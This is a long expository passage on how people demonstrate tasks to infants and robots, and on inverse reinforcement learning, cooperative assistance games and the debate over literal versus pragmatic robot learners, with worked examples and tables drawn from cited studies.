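Reasoning about why an adult chose a demonstration helps a child only if adults choose demonstrations with a learner in mind. Studies suggest that parents do, and that having a learner in mind affects both what they show and how they move.

### How parents move for infants

In 2002, Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn asked mothers to demonstrate five unfamiliar objects to their own infant or to an adult partner. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, mothers stayed closer to their partner, showed more enthusiasm, repeated themselves more and made larger movements when demonstrating to infants. Psychologists call this infant-directed action, or motionese. *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) notes that it is usually slower than movement meant for adults.

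Parents who exaggerate their movements are not performing the action the infant should learn. An infant who copied every detail would shake a rattle in slow, sweeping arcs. *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* cites evidence that the exaggeration still helps. Infants of 6 to 8 months and 11 to 13 months preferred to watch infant-directed actions, and other experiments found that such actions helped infants learn. But parents usually talk while they demonstrate. Schreiner and colleagues (2020), in *Infant-directed speech facilitates action learning*, found that mothers' infant-directed speech predicted how well infants learned an action, even after accounting for the mothers' movements.

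Parents may use teaching cues, such as eye contact, pointing and explanations, even when they aren't planning a lesson. In *Exploring Natural Pedagogy in Play with Preschoolers*, Sage and Baldwin (2012) told half of 32 parents that they would be teaching their three- or four-year-old and the other half that they would be playing. The two groups did not detectably differ in how often they used these cues. Parents gave 4.2 cues a minute in free play and 3.7 when an experimenter had asked them to teach the child about a new toy. With 16 parents in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but recordings of ordinary family play evidently contain a lot of teaching.

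Something similar happens in monkeys. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* describes long-tailed macaques that floss their teeth with hair. When their infants were nearby, the mothers paused more, repeated the movements more often and flossed longer in each bout. So exaggeration may not require the demonstrator to think about what the learner will conclude, though the mothers could also have flossed differently just because their infants were getting in the way.

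A robot watching a person doesn't know which parts of the scene matter, and roboticists have tried to use motionese to solve this problem. Nagai and Rohlfing gave a robot a model of attention that selects whatever stands out in colour, brightness, orientation, flicker or motion. *Moving higher and higher* reports their finding that motionese could help a robot decide what to imitate even if it knew nothing about the task or its goal. However, the model would presumably also select a brightly coloured sleeve. Engineers who want a more selective detector have little research to guide them, because the features of motionese have been described less precisely than those of infant-directed speech (Rohlfing et al., 2022).

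### Showing and doing

A parent might exaggerate only to hold a baby's attention. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) examined whether adults deliberately choose different actions when they want an observer to work out their goal. For example, a cook who is teaching might make a point of washing her hands after touching raw chicken so that the learner sees that it matters.

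Their model starts with someone who is just doing the task and chooses actions by Boltzmann rationality. An observer who sees this person follow a path j uses Bayesian IRL to work out P_observing(R | j), the probability of each reward function R. A demonstrator who is showing the task chooses a path according to what this observer would conclude from it:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observing(R | j′)^α

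The sum runs over all the paths the demonstrator is considering. The equation applies the general model of teaching to paths and rewards, and α again sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstration.

Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid three squares wide and two high. Suppose the demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, with one possible goal in each top corner. She can reach the left goal in two steps by going left and then up (the outer route) or up and then left (the inner route). Both routes are equally short, so someone who is just doing the task has no reason to prefer either. But a first step up would also make sense for someone heading to the right goal. The table shows this example, with invented numbers in the two "doing" columns.

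| Route | Chance if doing, goal on left | Chance if doing, goal on right | Observer's belief that the goal is on the left | Chance if showing left goal, α = 1 | Chance if showing left goal, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Up, then left | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Up, then right | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Right, then up | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

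Someone who wants the right goal but ends up at the left one by mistake is more likely to have gone up first, since that step made sense for reaching the right goal. The inner route is therefore slightly weaker evidence for the left goal, and a demonstrator who is showing the task should avoid it. Ho and colleagues prove that this preference holds whatever the exact numbers, as long as a person who wants the left goal is at least as likely to take the outer route as the inner one, and a person who wants the right goal is less likely to take the outer route than the inner one.

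The equation has no term for the demonstrator's effort. If extra steps carry little penalty, the model predicts that people will sometimes go back and forth, repeating a move that clearly indicates the goal.

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues analyzed data from 59 people recruited online, who moved around a larger grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. The other group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who didn't know where the reward was, performed after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route signaled the goal more clearly than the other. Participants who were showing a partner took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. They did this even though every route ended at the goal, which would have shown the partner where the reward was.

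For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way (0.83 trials against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that the people showing wanted their last moves to point directly at the goal. So people do more to make themselves clear than this model predicts.

The second experiment, with 58 people, used a richer reward function. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow one worth points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan were each either safe or carried a two-point penalty. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. They also told one group that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

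People who were doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it crossed a greater variety of safe colours and were slightly more likely to stay on coloured tiles after reaching one (87% of later visits, compared with 82%). They also returned to the same place much more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. The model of showing fitted their behaviour better than a model of someone doing the task carelessly. However, the researchers fitted the showing model's settings separately for each combination of safe and dangerous colours, and the best value of α ranged from 1 to 20.

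The two groups won about the same number of points. Stepping on safe tiles didn't lose points in this game, so detours didn't lower the score. A person who spends all day demonstrating how to fold laundry loses time with every detour, and may well make fewer of them.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task. It generally recovered the true reward function better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. This makes sense because a detour across purple tiles shows that they are safe, while an efficient route that never touches them could mean that they are dangerous or just out of the way.

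However, the researchers did not allow the algorithm to give any tile other than the goal a positive value. Without this restriction, an algorithm that takes demonstrations literally would probably infer that someone who walks back and forth between purple and cyan tiles enjoys them. Deliberate teaching could therefore mislead a standard algorithm in tasks where the engineer can't rule out this inference in advance.

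### How well untrained people teach

People who try to teach a robot often choose poor examples. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, measured this by comparing people with an algorithm that picks demonstrations for a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The algorithm picks the demonstration that rules out the most possible settings of the reward function. The best demonstrations tend to start where two routes are almost equally good, because the choice between them reveals how much the demonstrator cares about each feature. Where one route is obviously better, almost any reward function would lead to the same choice, so the learner learns very little. In simulations, a learner that saw optimal routes from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations as one taught by the algorithm in two of the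 tasks, and 8 times as many in the other two.

The researchers then asked 80 people to teach a robot to cross a foreign planet, with each person doing one of four tasks. When a participant clicked on a starting square, the computer drew the best route from there, so nobody could make a mistake in the route itself. Half of the participants were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also told that an informative path should show all types of terrain and start where other routes are good options too. The table shows how many people taught optimally and what share of the possible reward functions remained after their demonstrations.

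| What the robot had to learn | Optimal teachers, no guidance | Optimal teachers, with guidance | Share remaining, no guidance | Share remaining, with guidance | Share remaining, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Both targets are equally valuable | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
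| One target is twice as valuable | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Of the 40 people without guidance, 5 taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 with it. The groups were small, and the fall in uncertainty was statistically significant only for the task in which dark terrain carried a penalty. Even with guidance, most people taught much less effectively than the algorithm. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, while others started too close to the goal or gave too few examples.

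Adults did much better in the rectangle game, where they marked opposite corners much as the model of teaching predicts. This is probably because a teacher can easily picture the wrong rectangles a learner might draw, but has trouble picturing the wrong reward functions a robot might infer.

Practice can improve people's teaching. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, studied 20 novices who taught a robot arm to reach a target by rating eight of its possible movements. During training, half of them could see the ideal rating beside their own. Seeing the ideal rating improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill they had practised and by 70% on one they had not. Some of what they learned was counterintuitive. In one exercise, a large movement that lands exactly on the target gets the lowest rating because the reward function penalises large movements.

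The same team later studied ordinary demonstrations in *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026), where the robot learned by a form of behaviour cloning from 30 demonstrations per task. The researchers first scripted simulated demonstrations of grasping an object and inserting a peg, all of which succeeded. In some sets, the path, the angle of contact and the timing were all consistent, while in others one of the three varied. The variation lowered the trained robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average, so a robot can learn a task badly even from successful demonstrations.

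The researchers then trained ten novices to give consistent demonstrations, using a headset that displayed a corridor for the hand to follow, the right angle for the grip and a speed bar. Another ten practised just as much without these cues. Afterwards, both groups recorded new demonstrations without any guidance. Robots that learned from the trained group had success rates that were higher by 63 percentage points on average when lifting blocks and by 55 points on the longer task of putting two objects into a bowl in a set order. Two months later, with no further practice, the trained group still had an advantage of 24 points on a task with an obstacle and 39 points with various fruits. The sample was small, but the differences were large and carried over to tasks that the training had not covered.

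This advice and the finding that detours and loops help a machine learn apply to different kinds of learner. An IRL learner can infer what the demonstrator values from an unusual route, but such a route makes the next movement harder for behaviour cloning to predict. When the demonstrator does the same thing in several ways, 30 examples contain few instances of each. Demonstrations that suit one kind of machine can therefore be bad for another, and a novice has no way of knowing which kind they are teaching.

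### When the robot responds

People who teach children can watch the child's reactions and adjust. To test whether people do the same with a robot, Vollmer and colleagues asked 59 adults, almost none of whom had used robots, to teach a humanoid eight everyday actions. The movement mattered most in half of the actions, such as wiping a window with a sponge, while only the end position mattered in the rest, such as hanging up a phone. Participants believed that the robot was trying to copy them, but it learned nothing during the experiment.

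While the adults demonstrated, the robot either followed the action (by watching the object or looking ahead to where it would end up), looked around at random, or stared at one spot. Adults moved more slowly when the robot followed the action than when it stared (0.24 metres per second against 0.32), and took longer over each demonstration (9.0 seconds against 6.7). Their speed with random gaze fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The robot's gaze had no clear effect on pauses or on the shape of the movements, so it brought out only part of motionese.

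After each demonstration, the robot either copied the path or moved the object straight to its end position. Adults demonstrated an action 2.64 times on average when the robot went straight to the end, compared with 1.56 times when it copied the path. They tended to repeat the demonstration even for actions like hanging up the phone, where the researchers had expected them to accept any path. These teachers apparently wanted the robot to imitate their path even when emulating the result would have been enough.

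The random gaze result suggests that a robot only has to look attentive for people to adapt. However, *Effects of different kinds of robot feedback* (Fischer, Lohan and colleagues, 2013) found that people adjusted their behaviour when the robot responded to what they did socially, but not when it only tracked the objects they presented. Either way, a robot's behaviour can change the data it receives.

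It can also give people a false picture of what the robot has learned. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots and classified them by how closely the robot's learning followed the teaching. Their scale runs from robots that never learn from the interaction, to those that learn once after all the teaching has finished, to those that learn at intervals during the session, to those that learn continuously. They also recorded what each robot's behaviour would have led a teacher to believe.

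In the studies where the robot learned nothing, people still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to suit it. When a robot learned only after the session, people tended to give redundant demonstrations because they could not see what it could already do. One robot got more varied demonstrations by changing position between trials, although it was not learning at the time. These patterns come from only 20 papers, which Dallas and colleagues drew from a single reference list, but they support letting teachers see what the robot can do before they record more data.

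Fukushima and Tani (2026), in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, let a humanoid robot take part in its own lessons. The robot had to pick up a cylinder from various places and put it back in the centre of a table. It had ten lessons, each with a single demonstration followed by training. In one condition, a tutor moved the passive robot's arms through the whole task. In the other, the robot tried the task from the second lesson onwards, and the tutor pushed its arms only to correct it. The researchers repeated the experiment with an AI tutor, which stepped in when the robot's intended movement differed too much from the tutor's. After the last lesson, they tested the robot alone with the cylinder in new places.

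| Tutor | Largest error allowed | Success after passive lessons | Success after active lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 mm | 10% | 90% |
| Human | 44 mm | 10% | 77% |
| AI | 65 mm | 27% | 83% |
| AI | 44 mm | 13% | 67% |

Both tutors had to intervene less as the lessons went on. Fukushima and Tani attribute the result to consistency. When the robot was active, each new demonstration resembled what it already did, except where the cylinder's position required a change. This fits the evidence that varied demonstrations harm behaviour cloning. But the active robot also got corrections in situations its own mistakes had led to, which is the advantage of DAgger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The only human tutor was one of the experimenters, who knew what the study was testing. The AI tutor removes some of the concern about bias, because the same trained model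 taught in both conditions.

### What to tell demonstrators

Instructions to demonstrators should depend on how the machine learns. For behaviour cloning with a small dataset, people should use the same grip, path and pace each time but vary where the objects start. For reward inference, they should demonstrate choices between nearly equal options and include safe options they would normally have no reason to use. Letting people watch the robot attempt the task between batches of demonstrations would help in both cases. Cakmak and Lopes found that just asking people to be informative is not enough.

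Much of the new data for robots, such as the 20,000 hours of first-person video behind one of NVIDIA's recent models, comes from people who are not trying to teach. This video records efficient behaviour by people who already know what to avoid. If a cook never puts a certain pan in the oven, the video doesn't show whether the pan would melt or the cook just prefers the hob. Cakmak and Lopes's comparison with random starting points gives a rough idea of how many more demonstrations a learner needs without a teacher, because a competent worker also takes good routes from wherever the job happens to start. In their small grids, the learner needed 8 to 16 times as many.

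That may be an acceptable drawback when video of people working is cheap and demonstrations for a robot are expensive. Such video also shows how fast and how directly people do the job, whereas a robot that cloned motionese would wipe windows too slowly. But more video doesn't help with choices that workers never face. A few deliberate demonstrations could cover those cases if the dataset labels them as teaching. Otherwise, a learner could mistake a teacher's detour for a normal part of the work.

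## Machines that assume the demonstrator is teaching

A pragmatic learner assumes that a teacher's detour is meant to teach something, rather than being a normal part of the task. An engineer can build such a learner for reward functions by keeping the methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) but replacing the model of the demonstrator. The learner then looks for the reward function that someone would be trying to teach by behaving this way, instead of the one that would lead someone to behave this way when just doing the task.

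### Inverting a model of showing

Ho and colleagues wrote their model of showing as an algorithm, and one further step turns it into a pragmatic learner. If all the reward functions are equally likely at the start, the steps are:

1. List the reward functions the demonstrator might have, and compute the value of every action under each.
2. Turn these values into one Boltzmann-rational policy per reward function.
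3. List the paths the demonstrator might take, leaving out any that are too long or that every policy makes very unlikely.
4. Fill in a table with a row for each reward function and a column for each path. Each entry is the probability that someone just doing the task would take that path.
5. Divide each entry by the total of its column. The table now holds the beliefs of a literal learner.
6. Raise each entry to the power α and divide it by the new total of its row. The table now holds the probability that someone showing the task would choose each path.
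7. Divide each entry by the total of its column again. The table now holds the beliefs of a pragmatic learner.

Ho and colleagues stopped at step 6, since they were modelling demonstrators, and left the pragmatic learner to future research.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example. A robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a place she can reach equally quickly by either route. Someone just walking there is equally likely to take either route if the grass is allowed, and keeps to the pavement if it is forbidden. The table shows steps 4 to 7 for this example, with α = 1.

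| | Walks on the grass | Keeps to the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if doing, grass allowed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance if doing, grass forbidden | 0 | 1 |
| Literal learner's belief that grass is allowed | 1 | 0.33 |
| Chance if showing, grass allowed | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance if showing, grass forbidden | 0 | 1 |
| Pragmatic learner's belief that grass is allowed | 1 | 0.20 |

When the person keeps to the pavement, both learners start to doubt that the grass is allowed. The pragmatic learner doubts it more, because a teacher would probably have walked on the grass if it were allowed. In Milli and Dragan's version, the teacher always walks on the grass if it is allowed, which corresponds to a very large α. The pragmatic learner then becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

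Listing the paths takes the most computation. Step 1 requires solving one planning problem per reward function, and steps 4 to 7 take time proportional to the number of entries in the table. On a grid with four possible moves, there are 262,144 sequences of nine moves, so eight reward functions give about 2 million entries before any pruning. Each extra move multiplies this by four. Each extra tile colour that can be safe or dangerous doubles the number of reward functions, so three colours give 8 and twenty give more than a million. Ho and colleagues set the maximum path length at between 7 and 11 moves.

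### A game in which only the person knows the goal

The algorithm above assumes that the demonstrator is teaching but includes no reason for them to do so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives them one. It begins with two problems in using IRL to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that adopted a person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, but someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

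Their solution, cooperative IRL, is a game for two players. At each step, the person and the robot see the state of the world, each choose an action, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state is s, the person's and robot's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ represents what the person wants, which only the person knows. The rules don't require the person to teach, but the person benefits from teaching because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both. Researchers now often call these assistance games.

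In one version, the person gives a demonstration and the robot then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert acting only for herself makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot using IRL infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is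 between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), while an expert acting only for herself would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The robot in this example is a literal learner, so teaching can help even when the robot doesn't assume it is being taught. A pragmatic robot would infer a slightly different range for θ but make the same items.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid by IRL. In their example, the expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that place was. An instructive demonstration visited a second rewarding area too. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot earned more reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. It did best when it assumed the teacher would make a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that assumes no mistakes can't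 distinguish reward functions that have the same best path, and one that assumes random behaviour learns nothing.

### Robots and people who allow for each other

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combined this game with the model of teaching by Shafto and colleagues. The person chooses actions by Boltzmann rationality:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

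Here b is the robot's current belief about θ, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect. The robot uses this probability to update b by Bayes' rule. But Q depends on how the robot will interpret the person's action, and that interpretation depends on Q. The computer therefore has to find a Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the end of the task. This person teaches only as far as it helps get the job done, unlike the teacher in the original model, who cares only about what the learner believes.

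Fisac and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot's current guess is salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn, she does nothing. A literal robot fails to infer from this that she wants soup. From the same inaction, a pragmatic robot infers that she doesn't want salad, because she would have added spinach if she did, and it makes the soup.

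The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one of four recipes. The person makes fewer mistakes as β rises.

| The person's β | Person ignores what the robot infers, robot is literal | Person teaches, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The robot accounts for only part of the difference between these figures, because the person's behaviour also changes from column to column. The people were simulated and followed exactly the model that the pragmatic robot assumed.

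Real people might follow a different convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person could press a blue button to ask for a red object, as long as the robot expected this. The equations don't favour the obvious pairing. In a later cooking game, from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), the person adds tomatoes to signal soup and does nothing to signal a sandwich, whereas doing nothing signalled soup in the earlier game. Each meaning makes sense in its own game, but a newcomer would have to work out which one applied.

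Solving these games also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that cooperative IRL reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single planner cannot observe part of the state. This POMDP is exponentially easier to solve than the general problem of two players with private information, but the planner still has to consider every rule that assigns the person an action for each possible goal. With three actions and six recipes as possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules.

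Malik and colleagues removed this factor. The person knows her own goal, so the planner can compute her best action directly instead of searching through the rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds. However, POMDPs are hard to solve in general, so large games still need approximations.

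*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who learn to communicate over many rounds. It gives efficient algorithms whose reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is false.

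### Demonstrations chosen by a machine

Other researchers used machines as teachers, which shows how much good demonstrations can help when the teacher makes no mistakes. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm, for example, picks the demonstrations that rule out the most reward functions. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can stop too early. The algorithm measures the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the set of reward functions that remain. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, the learner infers that the actions have equal value, and the remaining set has no volume, just as a line has no area. The algorithm then stops as if the learner were certain, although infinitely many reward functions may remain.

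Brown and Niekum choose demonstrations by comparing actions, without measuring the volume of possible reward functions. They assume that a demonstrated action is worth at least as much as every alternative, and these comparisons limit what the reward function can be. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that supplies the most new comparisons, until it has covered all those implied by the teacher's complete policy. They also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to be informative, and report that it learns from such demonstrations more efficiently than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

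The same kind of covering problem arises in behaviour cloning. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that finding the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches even a simple behaviour-cloning learner is computationally hard. A greedy method, which always picks the demonstration that covers the most, finds a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

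A teacher can do better still by watching the learner's progress. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a driving simulator. The learner could already avoid other cars and stones but still had to learn to keep off the grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of a restricted lane. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, if the teacher knows exactly how the learner updates its reward function, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the learner within an error ε grows only as log(1/ε). Halving the error therefore takes a roughly constant number of extra demonstrations.

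A second teacher knew only how the learner performed in driving tests, which it gave after every five demonstrations. It then demonstrated on the road where the learner's expected reward differed most from its own. Both teachers taught much faster than one that chose demonstrations at random.

But adapting to the learner hurt performance when the learner couldn't represent what was being taught. In another test, the teacher's rewards favored driving in the restricted lane except when police were present. The learner's reward function could only add separate scores for the lane and the police, so it couldn't express the exception. The adaptive teacher kept demonstrating on that road, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations.

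In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) studied teaching with many possible goals. Two simulated robot arms arranged three blocks into 35 configurations, and a single movement could achieve more than one of them. For example, if a red and a green block are close together, moving a blue block next to the green one may also bring it close to the red one. A clearer teacher instead moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red.

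The researchers trained such a teacher by rewarding it whenever it could tell from its own movements which goal it had been pursuing. In situations designed to be ambiguous, it gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher. The researchers also trained some of the learners with the same kind of reward and call them pragmatic. These learners have no model of the teacher, so they are labeled self-checking in the table.

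| Teacher | Learner | Inferred the goal (100 demonstrations per goal) | Reached the goal (100 per goal) | Product of the two (100 per goal) | Product of the two (1,000 per goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Clear | Ordinary | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | Self-checking | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Clear | Self-checking | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

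Both changes helped, especially with fewer demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the change to the learner mattered more than the change to the teacher. But 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals is still 3,500, far more than a person would give a household robot. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess about the goal was right, which human demonstrators may not do. The result supports making behaviour easy to interpret, but the experiment didn't test whether a learner should assume it is being taught.

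### When the demonstrator is not teaching

Assuming that the demonstrator is teaching is risky. Suppose the person in the grass example isn't teaching and keeps to the pavement by chance. The evidence supports a probability of 0.33 that the grass is allowed, but the pragmatic learner puts it at 0.20 because it takes her not showing the grass route as a sign that there was no such route to show. In the toy example, the same mistake gives a probability of 0.90 when only 0.75 is justified.

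The error grows with repetition. If the person stays on the pavement on three walks and the learner treats each walk as a separate lesson, a literal learner assigns an 89% probability to the grass being forbidden, and a pragmatic one assigns 98%. A pragmatic robot that learned from videos of a cook could infer with high confidence that a pan would melt in the oven just because the cook never put it there.

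The opposite mistake is to take teaching for doing. A literal robot that watches a teacher keep to the pavement remains less certain than it could be. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse. They prove that, for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff, the four possible pairings have a fixed order from best to worst, although some may tie:

1. The person teaches and the robot is pragmatic.
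2. The person teaches and the robot is literal.
3. The person just does the task and the robot is literal.
4. The person just does the task and the robot is pragmatic.

The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a person who teaches, so the first pairing is at least as good as the second. With a literal robot, teaching by definition works at least as well as just doing the task, so the second pairing is at least as good as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for a person who is just doing the task, so the third pairing is at least as good as the fourth.

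The next table shows the order for the grass example. The error is the squared difference between the probability the robot assigns to the grass being allowed and the truth (1 or 0), averaged over both possibilities. In the last column, the teacher always walks on the grass if it is allowed.

| Person | Robot | Average error, α = 1 | Average error, clearest possible teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0.100 | 0 |
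| Teaching | Literal | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Doing | Literal | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Doing | Pragmatic | 0.180 | 0.250 |

A robot that watched nothing and kept its initial belief of 0.5 would also have an error of 0.25. So a robot that expects a perfect teacher gains nothing, on average, from watching someone who is just walking.

However, the order alone doesn't prove that a literal robot is the safer choice. The two mismatched pairings differ in the person as well as the robot, and part of the difference in their results arises because only one of the people teaches. An engineer can choose only the robot. In the table, with α = 1, replacing a literal robot with a pragmatic one reduces the error by 0.011 if the person teaches and increases it by 0.013 if she doesn't. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if more than about 55% of people teach, or 60% with the clearest possible teacher.

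Milli and Dragan's results with human data are harder to dismiss. They used the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on coloured tiles, and measured how often each robot's best guess among the eight reward functions was right. When people were just doing the task, the literal robot did better than the pragmatic one, as expected. When people were trying to teach, the literal robot still did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot had no advantage even though it used a leading model of human teaching, with settings chosen to match these people's behaviour.

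One possible reason is that people who are asked to teach don't always do so. The model of teaching fit better than the model of doing for only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. The swerving that Ho and colleagues saw in their simpler task was one such departure.

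Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a model that mixed teaching and doing. The model predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot did not infer the reward function any more accurately. This can happen because the inference depends on how much more likely a path is under one reward function than under another. A model can predict most paths well and still get this comparison wrong for the few paths that several reward functions would produce.

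The paper gives a small example with nine observations and two models. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the second does, but the second assigns a higher probability to the true causes, 0.148 compared with 0.125. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 where its data give 2, and using 3 would wrongly reverse this comparison.) An engineer should therefore test a model of the demonstrator by how well the robot recovers known goals, not just by how well the model predicts what people do.

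Performance also drops when simulated people don't teach. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, a simulated person and a robot made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the person took into account what the robot would infer. When she didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40% if she did.

### Replies to the objection

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal robots can be dangerously overconfident as well. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants either an L three blocks high or a shape only two blocks high. She can put the next block on top or at the side. Either is a good move for the L, but only the side works for the lower shape.

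A literal robot expects someone who wants the L to put the block at the side half the time. If it starts with a probability b that the demonstrator wants the lower shape, a block at the side raises this only to 2b/(1 + b), even if the robot assumes that she never makes mistakes. When b is less than 1/3, the result is still below one half, so the robot builds the L whatever she does. A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the L to put the block on top, since that would remove all doubt. It therefore concludes from a block at the side that she wants the lower shape, however unlikely it thought that was beforehand.

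Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic robot corrigible, meaning that the person can correct it. They also prove that a single round of this reasoning finds the best pair of strategies when the available actions are enough to tell the possible goals apart. In such games, a pragmatic robot doesn't need the computationally intensive planning that other assistance games require.

Their example also shows that a pragmatic robot can be the better choice without contradicting Milli and Dragan's proof. Suppose one person in four wants the lower shape, and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds the L, so it is right 75% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right if people teach. If they don't, half of those who want the L put the block at the side by chance, and the robot is right only 62.5% of the time. The four pairings are still in the predicted order, with the middle two tied,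 but the pragmatic robot is right more often overall if more than a third of people teach.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That is true for someone who knows how the robot will respond, but without that knowledge, she will also trigger responses with signals she never meant to send. Whether a pragmatic robot is safer therefore depends partly on whether its users have had a chance to learn how it interprets them.

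A signal such as "watch this" would keep the robot from treating ordinary work as a lesson. But the people in the teaching condition of the tile experiment knew that someone would learn from them, and the pragmatic robot still did no better with their demonstrations. The robot can use the signal to decide when to apply its model of teaching, but that model may still be wrong about how people teach.

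Milli and Dragan suggest improving the human's teaching instead, by making robots easier to teach. The paperclip game supports this, because the person gained a lot by teaching a literal robot, and so does the research on training novices. For now, a literal learner with a well-trained teacher looks like the safer default for reward inference, except when the robot's initial belief is so strong that nothing the person does can change it.

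### Language models as learners and teachers

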